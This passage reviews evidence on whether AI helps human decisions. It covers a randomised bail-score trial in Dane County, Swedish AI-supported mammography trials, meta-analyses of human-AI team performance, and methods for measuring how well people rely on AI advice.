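The researchers in these studies knew the right answers in advance, but in bail decisions some of the right answers never become known. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from a person's age and criminal history. It predicts whether the person will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent crime, and a formula turns these predictions into a recommendation. A computer calculated the score in every case, but the judge saw it only in randomly chosen cases. The researchers therefore know the system's recommendation even for the cases in which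 the judge did not see it.

The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the score and in 75.5% with it. When the two differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

### Counting mistakes that nobody sees

The judge can err in two ways, by giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. In slides for a talk on the study, Imai (2025), one of the researchers, gives the number of people in each group.

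| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The top row contains all the mistaken releases, while the bottom row includes an unknown number of people who did not need cash bail. Some of them paid and went free, but their behaviour after paying doesn't show what they would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

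Randomisation makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. Since chance decided when the judge saw the score, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people either got the bond, and is in the middle row, or had to post unnecessary bail, and is hidden in the bottom row. If the middle row grows by some amount, unnecessary bail must therefore shrink by the same amount:

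$$\text{change in unnecessary bail} = -\,(\text{change in successful releases}).$$

With the score, successful releases rose by 0.67 percentage points, so unnecessary bail fell by an estimated 0.67 points, although its rate in each group is unknown. Mistaken releases fell by 1.07 points. In total, the judge's mistakes fell by 1.74 points.

A difference that small could easily be chance, since a simple calculation from the counts gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjust their estimates for the characteristics of each case, also found no significant effect on mistakes about missed court dates, new arrests or violent crime. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but with a margin of several points, the score could still have made decisions somewhat better or worse.

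The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. A judge who often sees the score might learn to assess cases the way the score does, even when it isn't shown. Decisions made with and without the score would then look alike even if the score had improved both. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more credible, but that doesn't prevent the judge from learning from the score.

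### An algorithm that decided no cases

A judge made the final decision in every case, so comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder. When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are both right or both wrong, and the case doesn't affect the comparison. When the algorithm recommends cash bail and the judge gives a signature bond, the person's later behaviour shows which was right. The difficulty is with cases in which the algorithm recommends a signature bond and the judge requires cash bail.

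Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge and an algorithm agree on 70 cases out of 100. In 20 others, the judge releases people for whom the algorithm recommended bail, and 6 of them are arrested again, so the judge was right in 14 of these cases and the algorithm in 6. In the last 10, the judge requires bail against the algorithm's advice, and nobody learns who was right. Overall, the judge could have been right in as many as 18 more cases than the algorithm, if all 10 people would have been arrested again, or in 2 fewer, if none would have been. This range is narrower when the judge requires bail against the algorithm's advice less often.

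In the real data, 89 of the 943 cases without the score were uncertain in this way. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range further by using information from the other group. They found that the algorithm alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. For violent crime, it would also have made significantly more mistakes overall.

Whether the judge or the algorithm is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, the judge is better if an unnecessary bail decision does at least 0.35 times as much harm as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below these thresholds the data are inconclusive, so they never show the algorithm to be better.

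The same method can assess an algorithm that played no part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3 the facts behind the score and asked it to decide each case. It too was harsher than the judge and more often required bail when it was unnecessary. The judge may also have read a police officer's statement and heard from a defence lawyer about the defendant's family and job, so the result doesn't show that a judge reasons better from the same facts.

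These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. The definition of a right decision is also narrow, because it depends only on what the person would do on a signature bond. If someone would be arrested again either way, cash bail counts as correct even though it would not prevent the arrest.

### A new way of reading mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with an AI-supported workflow in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two workflows. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also supported the radiologists' decisions.

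The trial followed the women to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not find them and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}.$$

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had less reading to do with the AI.

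The rate of interval cancer was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026). This result met the trial's goal of showing that the new workflow was no worse, but the 12% difference could be due to chance.

The sensitivity figures are easy to misread, because most of the extra cancers found with the AI would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms. Together with the rates of interval cancer, the figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. Screening with the AI therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found similar detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1.

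If the AI workflow had caught those 0.2 interval cancers earlier and found no other additional cancers, sensitivity would have risen to about 77%. The rest of the rise comes from additional cancers, which add to both the numerator and the denominator. Finding them early may save lives, but sensitivity doesn't measure how often it does.

### What the trial leaves out

The mammography trial had no group in which the AI read the images alone, so it can't show complementary performance or how much the radiologists contributed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a separate study, compared an AI with the original readings of about 116,000 past examinations. The AI alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist. It would also have called back 6.5% of the women for more tests, compared with 5.5% for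 the radiologist. We can't tell from this how an AI alone would have done in the Swedish trial.

The trial also changed several things at once. The AI determined how many radiologists read each image and influenced how they read it. Radiologists may have read an examination more carefully because they knew it was high-risk. A hospital that adopts only part of the workflow can't count on the same result.

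In an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. An examination went to a group discussion if its AI risk score was above a set threshold, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This design shows which cancers the AI catches and the radiologists miss, but not how radiologists respond to the AI's advice.

Laboratory tests of radiologists with an AI are much quicker than a trial, but they can mislead. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* had radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. When the same examinations had gone through normal screening, sensitivity had been 61% and specificity 98%. In the laboratory, without AI, sensitivity was 81% and specificity 67%. Cancer is rare in ordinary screening, and radiologists who see it in half their cases become much more suspicious.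 With AI support, sensitivity fell to 75% and specificity rose to 86%. The AI, which its developers had calibrated for ordinary screening, seems to have brought the radiologists closer to their usual habits. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, sensitivity rose with AI support and specificity stayed the same.

### Choosing a design

| Study | What chance decided | Person alone | AI alone | What remains unknown |
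|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbots | Which help a participant had | No, the control group could search the web | Yes, with the full scenario | What people do when they are really ill |
| Exam questions | Which model a participant used | Yes | Yes | Whether the gains extend to open-ended work |
| Bail decisions | Whether the judge saw the score | Yes | Only within a range | Whether bail prevents crime |
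| Mammography | Which workflow a woman had | Yes, two radiologists | No | Which part of the workflow helped |

A hospital deciding whether to adopt the Swedish workflow needs a trial like the Swedish one, which measures what happens to patients. To improve the workflow, the hospital also needs to know whether the remaining mistakes come from the doctors or the AI. It can find this out by recording each doctor's answer before and after she sees the advice. Campagner and colleagues used seven clinical datasets of this kind and found complementary performance in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, who corrected too few of its mistakes to improve on it. As with the knee scans, though, committing to an answer first may affect the final one.

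The bail study's design is the most useful one where the law requires a person to decide. A person makes every decision, but researchers still learn something about how well the algorithm would do alone. The design works only if researchers can withhold the algorithm's advice at random and the people affected don't know who got it.

### What to test again after an update

The AI-alone results are the easiest to update. A developer can run a new model on the same scenarios, exam questions or stored mammograms without recruiting anyone. Researchers can also reuse the bail data, as in the test of Llama 3, because they know what happened to the people the judge released.

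Results for people using the AI don't carry over in this way. A judge who is used to one score may treat a new one differently, so measuring the new score's effect requires another randomised trial. The exam data also don't show whether someone who works well with one model will work well with the next, because each participant used only one. Giving the same people both models in random order would test this.

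Repeating the medical chatbot study for each major update would be affordable. Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than two months and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Using their simulated patients would cost even less, but a developer who relied on them could miss the same failures again.

Mammography is the hardest case because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*), and the results came out in January 2026. They apply to one version of the software, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

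A hospital can't wait that long to assess every update, but it can run the new version on old mammograms before switching. The most important cases are cancers that the old version rated high-risk and the new one does not. These negative flips carry an extra danger, because only one radiologist would now read the image, and she would know that the software had rated it lower-risk. The hospital should also check how many examinations the new version sends to a single reader. After the switch, it can track within months how many cancers screening finds and how many women are called back, while it waits for the interval cancers.

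## What hundreds of experiments show when pooled

A trial like the ones on bail or mammography covers one AI, one task and one group of people. To look for a general pattern, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier results. It includes 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, each of which measured people alone, an AI alone and people working with the AI. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so together they supplied 370 comparisons.

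To combine different kinds of scores, the researchers converted each comparison to Hedges' $g$. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

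On average, people with an AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the two partners working alone ($g = -0.23$, interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementary performance. On the imaginary test, they would score 6.4 points more than people alone and 2.3 points less than the better partner.

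The first figure may be too high. Small experiments tended to report larger augmentation, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such sign for the second figure, but its baseline may be slightly too high, because when a person and an AI are about equally good, the one that scored higher in an experiment may have done so by chance.

### Who was better alone

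The AI alone was better than the people in 249 of the 370 comparisons, and there the team fell short of it ($g = -0.54$). In the other 121, where people were better, the team beat both partners ($g = 0.46$). Weighting these figures by the number of comparisons gives

$$\frac{249 \times (-0.54) + 121 \times 0.46}{370} \approx -0.21,$$

which is nearly the whole overall shortfall. With equal numbers of each kind of comparison, the average would have been about −0.04. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which experiments researchers chose to run.

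Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on describing an AI's behaviour fits this. The AI was 73% accurate on both hotel reviews and birds, but the human-AI team beat it only on birds. People working alone were right 81% of the time on birds and 55% on reviews.

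But the same pattern can appear when people's judgement of advice doesn't change. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 30 cases, and one of them is right in each. She keeps her answer in 80% of the cases where she is right, and switches in 50% of those where the AI is right. If she is right on 20 of the 30, she finishes with $16 + 5 = 21$ right answers, one more than she would get alone. If the AI is right on 20, she finishes with $8 + 10 = 18$, two fewer than the AI. Because she favours her own answers, she loses more right answers when the AI is right more often. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, so a habit like this could have affected most of the results.

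Results also varied widely between experiments. Among 315 comparisons from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat both partners in 140, or 44%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites the meta-analysis while arguing against keeping a person "ceremonially" in the loop. That is reasonable advice where the AI is known to be better, but a hospital can't tell from the average whether its own doctors would add anything.

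### Deciding and creating

Results also depended on the task. When the task was to choose among options or give a number, teams did worse on average than the better partner alone ($g = -0.27$). When it was to create something open-ended, such as a summary or a piece of code, they did better on average ($g = 0.19$). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The gain on creation tasks was not, and it was based on only 34 comparisons, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.48.

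Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do well. A simpler explanation is that people were the stronger partner in these tasks. On creation tasks, teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 but people alone by only 0.52. On decision tasks, they beat the AI alone by 0.22 and people alone by 0.65, which suggests that the AI was the stronger partner there. The difference between the two kinds of task may therefore partly repeat the finding about who was better alone. If so, the difference could shrink as models get better at writing and programming.

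### Newer AI, similar results

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, asked the same questions about generative AI, using a meta-analysis that updates itself as new papers appear. Its October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them from the 2024 analysis. People with an AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$, interval 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than the better partner alone ($g = -0.35$, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

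The second result comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone. The two averages therefore describe largely different experiments, and those that tested the AI alone may be unusual. Also, if any of the 171 comparisons measured speed, the team would almost always do worse than the AI alone, because a person is rarely as fast as a program.

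The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that teams are doing worse than before. The two intervals overlap widely, and leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the newer shortfall to −0.20.

The new analysis also gives less support to the idea that teams succeed when the person is the stronger partner. People gained a lot from the AI when it was better than they were, but gained little when they were better. In the second case, augmentation and complementary performance both compare the team with the person alone, so the gain is small by both measures.

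AI agents did nearly all the work. They followed citations from papers already in the analysis, screened 15,495 records by title and abstract, chose 2,403 to review in full and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on a different company's model also checked samples of 30, and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. Even if it would have noticed every error, finding none in 30 papers is compatible with extraction errors in up to about 10% of papers, or about 40 of the 420.

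Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their audits were small and that models from different companies may make the same mistakes. They also included only peer-reviewed papers in English. As in 2024, smaller experiments reported larger augmentation.

### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI both did the whole task. Giving them different parts of it might work better, but only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance. Their average effect was positive ($g = 0.22$), but the interval was very wide (−0.42 to 0.87).

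In one experiment, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on features of a patient's case, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their feedback. In another, an AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and left the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's summaries and 5.8 for those people wrote without help.

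In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had larger augmentation ($p = 0.005$) and better results relative to the stronger partner ($p = 0.031$). The second result is weak evidence, because the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as the task or the participants' skill. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas for new experiments.

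### Participants who never learned whether they were right

Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of its experiments gave people little chance to learn. In the August 2026 revision of their reanalysis, the typical study had one session, a median of 30 trials, no practice and no outcome feedback. Participants received feedback in only 98 of the 370 comparisons.

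They compared how well the team did relative to its better partner when there was feedback and when there was none. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
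| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

Explanations alone had made no difference in the 2024 analysis. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people also get feedback on whether the AI was right, which lets them learn what a trustworthy explanation looks like. They found no sign that feedback mattered when the AI gave no explanations.

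None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the difference could have another cause. The +0.30 estimate comes from 24 comparisons in four studies, and its interval includes zero. In one of the four, the 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was about as accurate as its users, which makes complementary performance easier to achieve. Teams in that study did no better with explanations than with the AI's confidence scores alone, so the explanations can't be the reason they did well.

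Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the characteristics from the 2024 paper, and the effect of feedback was in the same direction each time. But recording which partner was better doesn't show by how much. Berger and colleagues also include 172 comparisons with explanations, while the 2024 paper lists 142.

However, most studies reported only an average over all trials, including early trials, before people had learned anything. The reanalysis may therefore understate how much feedback can help.

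### Experiments that did vary feedback

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, assigned feedback at random. Their 1,511 participants predicted how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw an explanation, and some learned after each revision what the couple had decided. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the advice:

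$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final prediction} - \text{first prediction}}{\text{AI's prediction} - \text{first prediction}}.$$

Someone who started at 40%, saw advice of 60% and moved to 50% would score 0.5.

Feedback increased trust more than explanations did, but neither improved people's predictions much. Feedback led some people to go beyond the AI's prediction and others to move away from it. After the AI did worse than their own first guess, participants trusted it less on the next couple of predictions and often went against its advice.

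This task was hard to learn from. Participants made only ten predictions that counted, and a good forecast often looks bad afterwards. If a perfectly calibrated AI gives each of ten couples a 30% chance of a second date, about three will want one, and the forecast will look bad for those three. Feedback probably helps much more in a task like CAJA, the assembly-line game, where the errors often followed an exact rule and players had many more rounds to find it.

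A few rounds of feedback may not be enough, even when every answer is clearly right or wrong. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments with feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants in the fifth conversation, about a question they had been unsure of.

### Relying too little, or on the wrong cases

A team can fall short because the person follows the AI too often or too rarely, or because she follows it on the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two problems by comparing her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely she and the AI each are to be right given that information, and chooses between their answers.

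Suppose a doctor and a classifier judge 100 patients. They agree on 70 and are both right about 65 of those. The 30 they disagree on fall into three groups.

| Patients on whom they disagree | Doctor right | Classifier right | Times she follows the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 young | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 middle-aged | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 elderly | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The doctor alone gets 78 patients right and the classifier gets 82. The ideal decision-maker would follow the classifier on the young and middle-aged patients and the doctor on the elderly ones, and would get $65 + 9 + 6 + 8 = 88$ right.

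The real doctor follows the classifier on only 10 of the 30. If she can't tell the patients within a group apart, she will get about 80 right in total. Her result, like the average result in the meta-analyses, would be augmentation without complementary performance.

She gets 8 fewer answers right than the ideal. If she still followed the classifier 10 times but chose the best 10 cases, which are the young patients, she would get $65 + 9 + 4 + 8 = 86$ right. So 2 of the 8 missed answers come from following the classifier too rarely, and the other 6 from following it on the wrong patients. Encouraging her to trust it more would not fix the larger problem. If she followed it twice as often in each group, she would get about 82 right, the same as the classifier alone.

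Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the partners could add:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}.$$

Here $R$ is the ideal score (88), $R_m$ the best score at her rate of reliance (86), $B$ her actual score (80) and $R_0$ the score of the better partner (82). Her reliance loss is one third and her discrimination loss is 1. They add up to more than 1 because she scored lower than the classifier.

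Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school questions from the 2021 study and found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this only slightly reduced their performance. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. They suggest that explanations should help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, rather than change how much people trust it overall.

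In an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker barely outperformed the AI. Including many experiments like this in a meta-analysis lowers the average, no matter how well people use the advice.

A third reanalysis looked at an experiment on predicting re-arrest. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice relied on it at closer to the right rate than those who saw it immediately, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Committing to an answer first, as the radiologists reading knee scans did, may therefore not always make people too stubborn.

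The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues in effect let the ideal decision-maker know which partner was right on each case. No real person could match this, so some of the discrimination loss may be unavoidable. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious calculation that groups similar cases. Their method also requires the person's unaided answer and assumes she picks either that answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover conversations in which the two arrive at a third answer.

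### When nobody could have known what to do

Measuring people against an ideal is fair only if they had the information they needed. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many experiments don't give participants that information. The paper appeared in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

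One of their examples is an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. They know that the AI is 80% accurate and that each mistake costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights are late. Suppose, to simplify the example, that the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its warnings are right 80% of the time. If only one flight in ten is late, they are right just

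$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%$$

of the time. A participant should follow the warnings in the first case and ignore them in the second, but she can't tell which case she is in. If she follows a wrong warning, the researchers might call it over-reliance, although she had no way of knowing better.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. At least 14 paid a flat fee, so participants had no financial reason to prefer one kind of mistake to another.

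Researchers can supply the missing information by stating how common each outcome is, showing solved examples, or giving feedback. But each round of feedback reveals little, so participants may need many rounds.

This criticism doesn't invalidate the averages in the meta-analyses. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show whether access to an AI changed people's accuracy, even if the participants lacked information. But such an experiment can't show that they made poor use of the information they had. A shortfall of −0.23 is therefore better evidence of how teams performed under these conditions than of how well people can use advice.

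Hullman and colleagues argue that people outside the laboratory have their own goals and knowledge, which an experiment doesn't reproduce by leaving out instructions. They therefore disagree that a vague experiment is more realistic because real users don't know the base rates either. A frequent traveller has some idea how often her usual flight is late and how much trouble a delay would cause her. A participant without this information has to guess what the researchers had in mind.
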